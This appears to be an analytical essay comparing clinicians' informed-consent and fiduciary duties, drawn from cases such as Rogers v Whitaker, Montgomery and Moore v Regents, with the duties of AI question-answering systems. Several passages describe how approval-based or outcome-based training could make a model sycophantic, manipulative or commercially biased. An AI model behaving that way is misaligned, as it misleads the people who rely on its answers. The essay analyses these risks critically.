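# Where the clinician-patient analogy breaks down for AI question answering

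## What a clinician owes a patient who asks, and why it looks like a model for AI answers

Informed consent is a patient's voluntary agreement to a medical procedure after a clinician has told them what bears on the choice. It is the core of modern medical ethics, and in many countries a doctor who neglects it can end up in court. Many people now ask AI systems about health and much else, and the systems reply in ordinary language. The builders of these systems face a problem that doctors faced first, which is that one party knows far more than the other, and the other has to act on what they are told. The party who knows more can steer the choice by what they mention, what they leave out and how they put it. Medicine has rules for this situation, and they look like a model for question-answering AI. Below, "the answerer" means the AI system and "the asker" means the person who questions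 it.

The medical rules are fairly young. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes ancient Hippocratic advice to conceal most things from the patient, including the prognosis. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, dates the first American liability for failing to explain a treatment's risks to the early 1960s. Cohen asks a related question, whether a human doctor must tell a patient that an AI system helped to form the recommendation. On his reading of American law, the doctor generally does not have to. In his cases the AI is a tool that a doctor uses, while the analogy in this report would put the AI in the doctor's place and hold its answers to the doctor's duties.

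### The five elements

Writers on informed consent usually divide it into five elements. The clinician explains the procedure, its risks and the alternatives (disclosure). The patient takes in the explanation (understanding). Nobody threatens or tricks the patient into a particular choice (voluntariness). The patient is capable of making the decision, which excludes a small child or someone unconscious (competence). The patient agrees, by signing a form or sometimes just by holding out an arm for the needle (consent).

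Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, say that scholars may agree on this list more than on anything else in the field, but deny that it defines informed consent. A physician who needs an operation she already knows thoroughly can give informed consent without being told anything. They think the phrase has two meanings. In the first, a patient authorises a professional to go ahead, with substantial understanding and free of other people's control. In the second, the consent satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol decides after long thought to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation as fully as anyone could, but the hospital still has no effective consent. Conversely, a patient who signs a form without reading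 it may satisfy the rules without giving informed consent in the first sense.

Courts deal mostly with the rule-governed kind of informed consent. Faden and Beauchamp call the legal doctrine "primarily a law of disclosure", because judges must be able to assign responsibility for an injury readily and fairly. Doctors came to think the same way. Beauchamp and Faden's *Informed Consent* (1995) describes a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what the term meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient's permission or agreement, and in a related question only 9 percent mentioned the patient's making a choice. Beauchamp and Faden think this focus on disclosure distorts the idea, and on the ethics they are probably right. But someone who wants a rule for a machine may prefer the distorted version, because it concerns what one party says, which anyone can inspect afterwards.

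### How much the clinician must tell

No doctor can tell a patient everything, so courts need a rule, called a disclosure standard, for which facts a clinician must tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three. Under the professional standard, doctors must tell patients whatever doctors customarily mention. Under the reasonable-person standard, they must tell patients whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. Under the individual standard, they must tell each patient whatever that patient would find relevant, given values that other people might think odd. According to Cohen, American states divide about evenly between a physician-based and a patient-based rule, though the two may blur in practice.

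The facts of *Rogers v. Whitaker*, decided by the High Court of Australia in 1992, show how the three differ. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at the age of nine. Christopher Rogers, an eye surgeon, advised an operation that would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore some of its sight. He did not mention sympathetic ophthalmia, a condition in which surgery on one eye leads to inflammation in the other. It follows roughly one such operation in 14,000, and slightly more often when the eye has an old penetrating wound, as hers did. Whitaker developed the condition and lost the sight in her left eye, and the operation did not improve her right.

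Reputable doctors disagreed in their testimony about whether they would have warned Whitaker of the risk. Under the professional standard, at least as English courts then applied it, Rogers should not have been liable, because a responsible body of medical opinion supported not warning her. But a reasonable patient with one working eye would probably have wanted the warning, since this was the only complication that could leave her with none. Whitaker had also questioned Rogers "incessantly" about complications. The day before the operation, she asked whether someone could cover her good eye so that nothing would happen to it, but she never explicitly asked whether surgery on the right eye could harm the left.

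The High Court of Australia upheld an award of 808,564.38 Australian dollars against Rogers. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. If the patient had two healthy eyes, a reasonable person might well attach no significance to a risk of one in 14,000, but under the second half of the test, a surgeon whose patient had repeatedly asked about her other eye would still have to tell her. The court saw a defect in the professional standard because medical opinion has already fixed what the doctor will disclose, so a patient's direct question logically makes no difference.

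Doctors must volunteer what matters, however, even if the patient doesn't ask. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had operated on a young man's back without mentioning a risk of paralysis of about one percent, and the American appeals judges rejected the idea that a patient must ask before the doctor has to speak. Patients may be frightened, ashamed or overawed, and few could pick out the right question before somebody had explained the situation. But the judges declined to adopt a fully individual standard, reasoning that a doctor can hardly know what each patient privately considers important and that it is fair to judge doctors only on what they could foresee.

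The judges also recognised two exceptions. In an emergency, a doctor may treat an unconscious patient without informing him first. A doctor may also withhold a fact if hearing it would endanger the patient, which lawyers call therapeutic privilege. The judges kept this second exception narrow, so a doctor may not withhold a fact because it might lead the patient to refuse a treatment the doctor thinks the patient needs.

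### Must the patient understand?

The court in *Canterbury v. Spence* took a narrow view of the doctor's duty to disclose. A doctor who makes a reasonable effort to convey enough information has met the duty, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, does not fully grasp it. If the duty were instead to produce a particular state of mind in the patient, disclosure would be less useful as a way to limit an adviser's influence over the patient's thinking.

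Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, defend something similar on philosophical grounds. They start from a 2001 survey of American patients in cancer trials, in which 29 percent wrongly agreed that the trial treatment had already been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40 percent were unsure. If valid consent requires people to understand everything they should be told, then much medical research is being done without valid consent, yet hardly anyone in the field acts as though it is.

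Millum and Bromwich's main argument compares two imagined trials of a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first, the researcher knows only about A and B. She discloses both, adds that there may be unknown risks, and the volunteer agrees. In the second, she also knows about C but doesn't disclose it, and otherwise says exactly the same. Both volunteers understand the same things, but only the first has given valid consent, so the difference must lie in the researcher's conduct. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the main purpose of disclosure is to prevent an illegitimate kind of control by the person who asks for consent. They still require understanding, but much less of it. The volunteer has to know that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to.

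Many ethicists disagree and hold that the purpose of disclosure is comprehension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good argument for their view. A doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk ought to try again, even if the explanation was excellent and nobody suspects deceit. That duty is hard to explain if disclosure is only meant to prevent abuse. I don't think the two trials refute this argument.

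The two camps do agree that the doctor should not aim at a particular reply. Beauchamp and Faden, who care a great deal about understanding, also require that the patient's agreement be free of influences that "engineer the outcome". On their view, the doctor should want the patient to understand the risk and then let her weigh it.

### Three ways to score an answer

A language model, the kind of program behind today's AI answers, produces text one small piece at a time. Its makers first train it on an enormous body of writing until it is good at predicting what comes next. Then they have it produce answers, which a person or another program scores, and adjust its internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score that training increases is called the training objective. This second stage uses only the score, not the reason an answer earned it, so a great deal depends on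 what the score measures.

A patient in Whitaker's position might ask an AI the question Whitaker never quite asked, whether surgery on her bad eye could harm her good one. The AI's developers could score the reply in three ways.

Evaluators could score the reply on correctness by checking it against the medical evidence, which supports the answer "yes, rarely, about once in 14,000 operations." The patient's reaction would not affect the score.

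Developers could train a model on user approval, scoring its answers by whether the patient presses a thumbs-up button or by which of two replies a hired rater finds nicer to receive. This often works, because people tend to like accurate and useful answers. But a frightened patient may prefer to hear that her operation is routine even if it isn't, and when approval and accuracy conflict, this training rewards the answer people prefer. The predictable result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their benefit.

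Developers could instead score a reply by what the patient believes or does afterwards. A clinic might reward replies that lead patients to book the operation. A kinder developer might reward replies that lead patients to true beliefs about the risk, but even that score ignores how the reply produces those beliefs, so a lurid story about a blinded patient could raise it as much as the evidence does.

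When training scores answers by the asker's approval or by their effect on the asker, it favors answers for what they do to the asker's mind. This can lead to manipulation, which is influence on a person's beliefs that is chosen for its effect on them and works by means other than giving them good reasons. Training can select manipulative wording because it scores well, even if no person chooses it, and the developers may never notice. A model trained this way won't necessarily manipulate people, but the score does nothing to discourage it.

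Correctness is an incomplete standard for judging answers. Everything Rogers told Whitaker about the operation could have been true, and she would still have lacked the fact she most needed. Many questions, such as whether to have the operation, have no answer key. When human graders judge correctness by reading the reply, the score partly measures whether the reply convinced them, which is a form of approval.

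Medical disclosure seems like a useful model for AI answers because it prescribes what the doctor must say, not what the patient ends up believing. A disclosure standard specifies which truths an answer must include, so a grader could check a transcript for them without knowing what the asker felt, thought or did next. If Rogers had given Whitaker the warning, he would have met this duty whether or not she went ahead with the operation.

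One difficulty is that, under patient-centred standards, the answerer still needs some idea of what the asker cares about, though this is needed to select facts, not to persuade her. Another is that a rule about content doesn't govern presentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a doctor who puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis to make it sound more hopeful, and leaves open how far such mild manipulation undermines consent. A model that must include certain facts, but whose training otherwise rewards approval, could learn to put them where the asker is less likely to notice them.

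### Testing whether a safeguard carries over

A safeguard is a rule, institution or practice that protects the person who relies on advice. We can test whether a medical safeguard would work for AI by identifying what it does, which features of medicine make that possible, and whether an AI answerer has those features. The test applies to the duty of disclosure, which British judges in the Montgomery case tied to a decision the patient faces. It also applies to a fiduciary's legal obligation to act in the patient's interests, and to a doctor's licence, which a state can revoke.

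Faden and Beauchamp note that some consent rules require a one-day wait between the request for consent and the procedure. One purpose of such a wait is to let the patient reconsider away from the person who asked. This can work because the operation is separate from the conversation and the hospital controls when the operation happens. An AI system that only answers questions has no such interval, because any effect on the asker's beliefs has begun once she has read the reply. If the system also acts for her, by booking the surgery or moving her money, a wait before the action could again give her time to reconsider.

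A clinician's duty to disclose rests on more than the patient's question. Rogers had examined Whitaker, had heard her questions over several weeks, and could be ordered by a court to pay damages for failing to warn her. He also knew which operation she was deciding on, whereas a person who asks a chatbot how eye surgery works may not be making a decision at all.

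## Montgomery v Lanarkshire: a duty to inform that depends on a pending decision

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby and had to decide between a vaginal birth and a planned caesarean section. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes, and diabetic women tend to have large babies with much of the weight on the shoulders. Sometimes such a baby's head comes out but the shoulders stick behind the mother's pelvis, which doctors call shoulder dystocia. A planned caesarean avoids the problem, and Montgomery could have had one if she had asked.

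The UK Supreme Court had fairly exact figures on the risks in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). A diabetic mother had a 9 to 10 percent chance of shoulder dystocia. In about 70 percent of cases, midwives can free the baby by forcing the mother's knees up towards her shoulders. If that fails, a doctor may have to push the baby's head back into the womb and operate, or cut through the joint at the front of the mother's pelvis. Of mothers who have shoulder dystocia, 11 percent bleed heavily afterwards and 3.8 percent suffer the worst kind of tear. About 0.2 percent of the babies have nerve damage in the arm, and in fewer than 0.1 percent a trapped umbilical cord causes cerebral palsy or death. A planned caesarean carries an extremely small risk for the mother and almost none for the baby.

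Dina McLellan, the obstetrician, told Montgomery that the baby was larger than usual but did not mention shoulder dystocia. She agreed in court that a 9 to 10 percent risk of it was high. But she thought a grave injury to the baby very unlikely, and she rarely raised the subject with diabetic patients. She testified that if she did, "then everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she did not believe was good for mothers. She also decided against a last ultrasound scan because the earlier ones were making Montgomery anxious. McLellan would have offered a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. She estimated 3.9 kilograms, but that was for a date five days before the planned birth, and she ignored the scan's 10 percent margin of error.

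The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms, and his shoulder got stuck during birth. He was short of oxygen for the twelve minutes between the appearance of his head and his delivery. He has cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs and a paralysed arm, both of which a caesarean would have prevented.

### What the judges decided

Montgomery lost in the Scottish courts, which applied the professional standard, because other responsible doctors would also have kept silent. She had told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size and whether she could deliver it, but the courts held that she had never asked about specific risks. The appeal judges in Edinburgh thought general worries "set no obvious parameters for a required response".

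The UK Supreme Court reversed the decision and abandoned the professional standard for disclosing risks. A doctor must now take reasonable care to ensure that the patient knows the material risks of the recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternative. The judges adopted the two-part Australian test of materiality from Rogers v Whitaker, which covers what matters to the particular patient as well as to a reasonable one. They refused to set a percentage above which a risk is material. Materiality depends largely on how the complication would affect the patient's life, what she hopes to gain from the treatment and what risks the alternatives carry.

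The judges, like the American judges before them, refused to make the duty depend on the patient's questions, because the patients who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it.

They also allowed the American court's two exceptions, for emergencies and for information that would seriously damage the patient's health, and added a third for a patient who makes clear that she would rather not hear about the risks. McLellan's reason for not mentioning the risk fell under none of these. It also helped to prove the case against her, because if she was sure that any diabetic woman who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, she knew that the risk was material.

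The courts also had to decide causation, meaning whether Montgomery would have chosen differently if she had been told. The answer depended on which risk the judges imagined her hearing about. The Scottish courts considered the minute risk of grave injury to the baby and found that she would still have chosen a vaginal birth. The Supreme Court thought they should have considered the 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia itself, which is a frightening emergency for the mother even when the baby is unharmed. It concluded that she would probably have had a caesarean if told of that risk.

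### The American source

The wording of the British test comes from an American case, *Canterbury v. Spence*, in which the judges asked whether a reasonable patient "would be likely to attach significance to the risk" when choosing whether to have the treatment. Lord Scarman used nearly the same words in the British case *Sidaway* in 1985, but most of his colleagues left more of the decision about what to tell patients to medical opinion. One of them, Lord Bridge, saw the logic of the North American doctrine but thought it impractical. The Supreme Court sided with Scarman thirty years later in *Montgomery*.

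The doctors in the two cases also gave similar excuses for not disclosing a risk. William Spence, the surgeon in the American case, testified that telling patients about the one percent risk of paralysis might put them off an operation they needed.

The American judges were also more explicit about when the duty arises. They placed it at "the occasion for decision" about a particular treatment. That decision also limits what a doctor must disclose. A doctor need not mention dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection, dangers that the patient has already discovered, or anything that has no bearing on whether to have the treatment. So the duty presupposes that the patient now faces a specific decision, by which one can judge whether a fact is relevant.

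### How a decision ranks the facts

Suppose a patient must decide between treatments A and B. Treatment A is worth 10 to her if all goes well and −90 if there is a complication. Treatment B is worth 5 whatever happens. If the probability of the complication is p, then A is worth 10(1 − p) − 90p on average, or 10 − 100p. She should prefer A as long as p is below 5 percent.

Suppose she believes that the risk is 1 percent. She values A at 9 and picks it. If her doctor tells her that the risk is 10 percent, she values A at 0, switches to B and gains 5. If the doctor tells her that it is 3 percent, she values A at 7, which still beats B, and she stays with A. Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves the choice. To this patient, the 10 percent figure would be worth 5, while the 3 percent figure would be worth nothing, as would the name of the surgeon who invented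 treatment A. Once she has a choice between A and B, the doctor can rank the facts about them by value and start with the most valuable.

The legal duty is wider than this. A doctor must mention a 3 percent chance of a disaster because a reasonable patient would surely attach significance to it, even if she went ahead. Whether she would have chosen differently matters only if she sues. *Canterbury v. Spence* treated that question as part of causation, so a patient who would have had the operation anyway gets no damages for the doctor's failure to mention the risk.

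There are two good reasons for the wider duty. First, risks add up. If treatment A had two equally severe complications, each with a 3 percent chance, neither alone would change the patient's mind, but together they would bring A down to 4 and she should switch to B. (The American judges spoke of a "cluster of risks".) Second, the doctor doesn't know what values the patient assigns. Another patient might value B at 8, and she would drop A on hearing of a 3 percent risk. A doctor who mentioned only the facts he expected to change the decision would have to guess each patient's values, and McLellan's evidence suggests that doctors might guess in favour of the treatment they prefer.

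### Who decides what the options are

Someone has to choose the two options that the patient in the example starts with. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court left that choice largely to doctors. Neil McCulloch died in 2012, aged 39, when fluid around his heart stopped it from filling. He had gone home from hospital the day before. A cardiologist who saw him on the ward four days before his death had not suggested anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he told her he had no pain and because the diagnosis was unclear. One expert testified that doctors would usually prescribe the drugs anyway, to reduce the fluid. Another saw no benefit in them for a patient without pain and also cited McCulloch's stomach trouble.

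McCulloch's family argued that a court should decide which alternatives are reasonable, just as it decides which risks are material. The judges disagreed, and explained the law with an imaginary patient who has ten possible treatments. Her doctor, supported by a responsible body of medical opinion, considers four of them reasonable. He must tell her about all four, not just the one he prefers, with their advantages and risks, and about having no treatment if that is reasonable too. He need not mention the other six, even if other responsible doctors would offer them. The judges feared that a longer list would confuse patients and push doctors into defensive medicine.

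The family's lawyer said that this approach "hollows out" the patient's right to choose. The UK Supreme Court rejected that, but the objection has some force. If a treatment C were worth 8 to the patient in the example and her doctor had ruled it out, full information about A and B would not lead her to it. One argument for the rule is that it gives each party the part they know best. Doctors know which treatments are medically sensible, and the patient's own circumstances determine what she needs to hear about them. An AI system answering a medical question could take the list of options from clinical guidelines, but outside medicine there is often no profession whose list everyone would accept.

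### Questions with no decision behind them

Suppose somebody types "tell me about childbirth". A true answer could cover hormones, the stages of labour, pain relief, the history of midwifery or how often a baby's shoulders get stuck. There is no choice between A and B for a fact to improve, so the calculation gives no reason to put one fact before another.

Answering "Is nuclear power safe?" requires a comparison, and the asker may have in mind coal, wind or doing without the electricity. She may be worried about accidents or radioactive waste, and about the people who work at the plant or people born centuries from now. Nobody can sensibly consider a power station in isolation from its alternatives, and Lady Hale made the same point about medical procedures in her separate opinion in *Montgomery*.

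Which facts belong in an answer depends on what the asker wants them for. The figures from Montgomery's case illustrate this. A pregnant woman with diabetes might want to know about shoulder dystocia because she has to choose how to give birth, while a student midwife might want to know because she will have to deal with it. The table ranks the facts in a plausible order of importance for each woman.

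| Fact about shoulder dystocia | Pregnant woman | Student midwife |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 percent risk of it | 1 | 3 |
| A planned caesarean carries very little risk for mother or baby | 2 | 4 |
| Forcing the mother's knees up towards her shoulders resolves about 70 percent of cases | 3 | 1 |
| Staff should at once call an obstetrician, an anaesthetist and a team to resuscitate the baby | 4 | 2 |

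The details are debatable, but if an answer has room for only two facts, these two women should get completely different facts, all of them true.

An answerer that doesn't know which of them is asking still has to choose what to include. If the reply opens with the 70 percent, childbirth sounds manageable. If it opens with a doctor cutting through a pelvis, childbirth sounds terrifying. Neither reply is false, and it would be hard to show that either leaves out something it had to include. In Montgomery's case the judges could name exactly what McLellan should have said, because Montgomery was going to give birth and there were two ways to do it. The appeal judges in Edinburgh were wrong that her worries set no parameters for a reply, since her pregnancy set them, but their remark does apply to a stranger who asks a chatbot about childbirth.

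This weakens one reason for using medical disclosure as a model for AI, which is that a grader could check a transcript against a list of facts the answer had to contain. Without a pending decision, there is no obvious way to draw up that list. The AI therefore has discretion over which truths to tell, and whether it uses that discretion to steer people will depend on what its training rewards.

Teachers and encyclopedia editors have always had the same discretion, and hardly anyone thinks they need a doctrine of informed consent. That is a fair reason not to be alarmed by every open question, and a reason to doubt that the doctor is the right model for answering such questions.

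### Ways to narrow an open question

The answerer could ask why the person wants to know, as clinicians often do. One short exchange may reveal that someone who said "tell me about childbirth" faces the choice that Montgomery faced. But asking has the same weakness that the UK Supreme Court found in waiting for patients to ask the right question. A woman who doesn't know that she could request a caesarean may reply that she is just curious. Many people really are just curious, so the answerer can't tell from that reply whether she has a decision to make.

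A chatbot could also guess what decision the user faces. The law expects some guessing from doctors, who are responsible for what they should have realised about the particular patient. The court in *Canterbury v. Spence* thought this fair partly because a doctor can find out a patient's background and condition. McLellan had Montgomery's scans and knew about her height, diabetes and worries, but a chatbot may have only a single sentence to go on.

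It can still weigh the expected gain against the expected loss. Suppose that one asker in fifty is like the patient in the example, for whom the 10 percent figure is worth 5. If the answer includes the figure, that asker gains 5, and the other forty-nine read a sentence they didn't need and that may frighten them. Including it is worthwhile as long as each of them loses less than about 0.1. This is a sensible way to write for strangers, and people who write good hospital leaflets probably do something close to it by instinct. But the share of askers who benefit and the loss to the rest are both guesses. A developer who preferred to leave the figure out could choose guesses that justified doing so, and nobody would know unless the developer published them.

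On a contested matter such as nuclear power, the answerer could set out the main views and leave the asker to judge. This resembles the doctor who has to describe all four reasonable treatments. But in medicine, a responsible body of professional opinion supports the list of four. Engineers, radiation doctors, economists and people who live near the plants all have some claim to say which views about nuclear power are reasonable, and none of them can overrule the others. Somebody must still decide which views count as the main ones, which comes first and how much space each gets. A longer answer doesn't remove the need for these choices, and it may overload the asker. The Supreme Court warned doctors that they do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information".

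The answerer has the least discretion if it answers exactly what the person asked and then stops. That works well for a question like "how often do diabetic mothers have shoulder dystocia?", but as a general rule it is the one under which Montgomery lost in Scotland. Whitaker, the Australian patient, never thought to ask the question that would have saved her sight, yet she won her case. Even a direct question can get a useless answer. In the American case, the patient's mother asked Spence whether the operation was serious, and he told her it was no more serious than any other. And a request like "tell me about childbirth" doesn't specify what the answer should include, so an answerer can't limit itself to exactly what was asked.

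A mixture of these seems better than any one of them. The answerer can reply briefly to the question, state the purpose it has assumed, and mention what it would add for a different one. A general answer about childbirth might tell readers who are pregnant and have diabetes that they have a choice to make and which risk to ask about. A woman in Montgomery's position would then learn this without first having to explain her situation. The answerer still picks which purposes to mention, but readers can see what it has picked and tell it if their own purpose is different.

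### A language model inside a consent process

None of this is needed when a doctor has already set up the decision. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) proposes placing a language model between two conversations with a doctor, but reports no trial. In the first conversation, the doctor discusses the patient's goals and values and introduces the system. The patient then puts her questions to a clinically validated model, whenever and for as long as she likes. The model writes a report on what she asked, what worried her and what she seems to have misunderstood. The doctor reads the report, goes over whatever is still unclear and obtains her consent.

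Here the analogy between a clinician and an AI system mostly holds. The patient faces a known choice, her doctor can determine which treatments are reasonable, and the last person she talks to before she decides is someone she can sue. A grader could list the material risks of the operation and check that the model had mentioned them, but could not check whether the patient had understood them.

The model might also do some things better than a busy doctor. Allen and colleagues note that patients hold back questions they think are trivial, for fear of wasting the doctor's time, and they may be less shy with a machine. That would not have helped Montgomery, because McLellan already knew about her worries. But Allen and colleagues also expect a model to standardise the core information, which varies a good deal even between one surgeon's patients. A model that had to mention shoulder dystocia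 to every diabetic woman would have told Montgomery about it, whatever her obstetrician thought of caesareans.

Under the proposal, the model would also help the patient work out what she values, and a list of material risks offers little protection in that task. Allen and colleagues warn that the wording and order of the model's questions could suggest how much length of life a patient should give up for quality of life. Such questions could change the 10, the −90 and the 5 in the worked example even if every risk the model reported was accurate. Allen and colleagues suggest that the model should offer the patient several ways of weighing her values and encourage her to put her reasons in her own words. They also want auditors to examine, for instance, whether it presents the same statistic as a chance of survival or of death.

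Allen and colleagues explain why comparing the choices of patients who did and did not use the model is an inconclusive test for steering. If the model works, patients will understand more and some will choose differently. A patient who moves from A to B because she has learned that the risk is 10 percent looks the same in the statistics as one whom the model steered to B. Allen and colleagues would rather check whether the choice fits the values the patient expressed earlier, whether it stays the same when she reconsiders, and whether she can explain it in her own terms. The check against earlier values should use what she told the doctor in the first conversation, before the model could influence her.

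They also warn that a system might direct patients towards the treatments that earn the most money. A complete and accurate account of the risks would not include who profits from the patient's decision.

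## Moore v Regents: disclosing the adviser's interests, and who owes loyalty when software answers

In October 1976 John Moore, who had just learned that he had a rare blood cancer called hairy-cell leukaemia, went to the medical centre of the University of California in Los Angeles. His physician there, David Golde, confirmed the diagnosis, told him that he had reason to fear for his life, and said that removing his spleen would slow the disease. Moore signed the consent form. By Moore's account, Golde already knew that Moore's blood could be worth a great deal to researchers and companies, and before the operation he gave written instructions for pieces of the spleen to go to a research unit, without telling Moore about either.

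For almost seven years afterwards Moore travelled from his home in Seattle to Los Angeles, because Golde told him that his health required the visits and that nobody could do the procedures elsewhere. Golde took blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. By August 1979 he had used Moore's white blood cells to grow a cell line, a population of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory. The university patented the cell line. A biotechnology company gave Golde the rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least 330,000 dollars over three years, and the sum rose by 110,000 dollars when a drug company joined the deal. When Moore asked whether his blood had any commercial value, he was assured that it had none.

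In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California assumed that Moore's allegations were true, since it had to decide only whether they would entitle him to sue. It held that he could not sue over his cells as stolen property, but that he could sue his physician, Golde, for not disclosing a personal interest in them. A physician who asks for consent must disclose any research or financial interest, unrelated to the patient's health, that may affect his medical judgment.

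Moore's doctor, Golde, argued that research on a spleen after surgeons have removed it cannot harm the patient. The judges agreed, but only where the doctor thinks of the research after the operation. A doctor who already plans it may let it influence his recommendation, "consciously or unconsciously", and a reasonable patient would want to know that. Moore therefore did not have to show that the operation was unnecessary. The judges admitted that discussing research and money might distract a patient from his own health, but they left it to the patient to decide how much those interests mattered.

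Even if Golde had accurately described every danger of the operation, Moore would have had no reason to ask a second doctor whether he needed it, or to ask a doctor in Seattle whether he had to keep flying to Los Angeles.

### What disclosure does to the advice

Disclosing an adviser's interest does not remove it, so the patient must allow for it. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, lists three conditions for this to work. The patient must be able to judge how far the interest has influenced the advice, he must be able to correct for that influence, and the disclosure must not itself cause harm that he fails to correct. Each condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Cain cites research in which many people accepted that a conflict of interest might sway doctors in general, but few could imagine it swaying their own doctor.

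In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore (not the patient in Moore v Regents) tested disclosure with jars of coins. The participants were 147 students. Some were estimators, who saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from about three feet away, guessed its value, and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. The others were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

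The experimenters paid one group of advisers for the accuracy of the estimator's guess. They paid the other two groups more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to 5.50 dollars. In one of these two groups, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. All the advisers also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The true values averaged 18.16 dollars.

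| Average per jar, in dollars | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
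| Adviser's earnings | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest made suggestions $3.32 above their private estimates when the conflict was not disclosed, and $7.10 above when it was. Disclosure made the estimators they advised warier, but not by enough. It raised the average suggestion by $4, while the gap between the suggestion and the estimator's guess grew by only about $2.50, a change that could be chance. The increase in the estimators' errors was statistically significant, but the changes in earnings fell just short of the usual threshold. The evidence that disclosure made the advice worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it transferred money from the estimators to the advisers.

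Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. The adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect they call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later studied both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Cain points out a flaw in the coin experiment. Nearly everyone guessed too low, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly marked it down could end up further away. He therefore describes a second experiment with 261 people, who were given much better information about each of four houses near the campus in Pittsburgh. Every estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and the advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about 204,000 dollars on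 average. Those paid for high guesses suggested 236,137 without disclosure and 255,394 when they had to disclose how they were paid. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly and in the right direction, yet disclosure had similar effects on what people earned.

Even a blunt warning may have little effect. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from a person who wanted their answer to be artificially high. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggested figures, and the warnings made no significant difference.

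Other laboratories have found disclosure less harmful. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions or professional norms seem to soften its bad effects, but reply that disclosure does best when experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That would be reassuring if clients could tell good advice from bad, but Moore could hardly have found out by himself whether he needed the operation.

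If a chatbot disclosed that its developer earned a commission on a recommended product, moral licensing might not apply to the chatbot, since it presupposes a conscience, though it could still apply to the developer's staff. Disclosure could still lead the chatbot to exaggerate. If the developer trains the model to increase sales, and customers who read the disclosure discount its praise, stronger praise will score better and training will favour it.

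### Eliminate the conflict, neutralise it, or stop

Fiduciary law requires more than disclosure. A fiduciary is someone legally bound to act in the interests of a person who depends on their judgment, such as a trustee who manages a child's inheritance. Their core duty is loyalty, which forbids them from putting their own or a third party's interests above those of the person they serve. Lange (2026) writes in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if they can. If they can't, they must neutralise it, so that it does not shape their judgment. If that is impossible too, they must stop the activity.

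Golde could have eliminated his conflict by giving up the research and the shares, or neutralised it by letting a doctor with no stake in the cells decide whether the spleen had to come out and how often Moore had to return. If he did neither, he should have referred Moore to another doctor. The California judges required less, allowing Golde to keep his interest as long as he disclosed it. They noted that no law stops doctors from doing research in the field they practise in, and that medical progress often depends on such research.

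A person can also breach a duty of loyalty without causing harm. In Lange's example, a trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgment he could rely on without waiting to see how it turned out.

Courts and scholars disagree about how far the law holds doctors to these duties. Mehlman, in *Why Physicians Are Fiduciaries for Their Patients* (2015), collects rulings from most American states that call the relationship fiduciary, but also finds courts in Alabama, Delaware and Minnesota that deny it. Courts in ten more states, including California in a 2010 appeal ruling, have said that patients cannot sue for breach of fiduciary duty as such and must sue for malpractice instead. Mehlman thinks the doubters are mistaken, often because they confuse the remedies patients have with the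 duties doctors owe. But he quotes Marc Rodwin, a legal scholar who concluded that courts enforce fiduciary duties against doctors only for a few purposes, such as confidentiality and informed consent. Rodwin observes that doctors often accept gifts from drug companies, which an ordinary fiduciary could not do.

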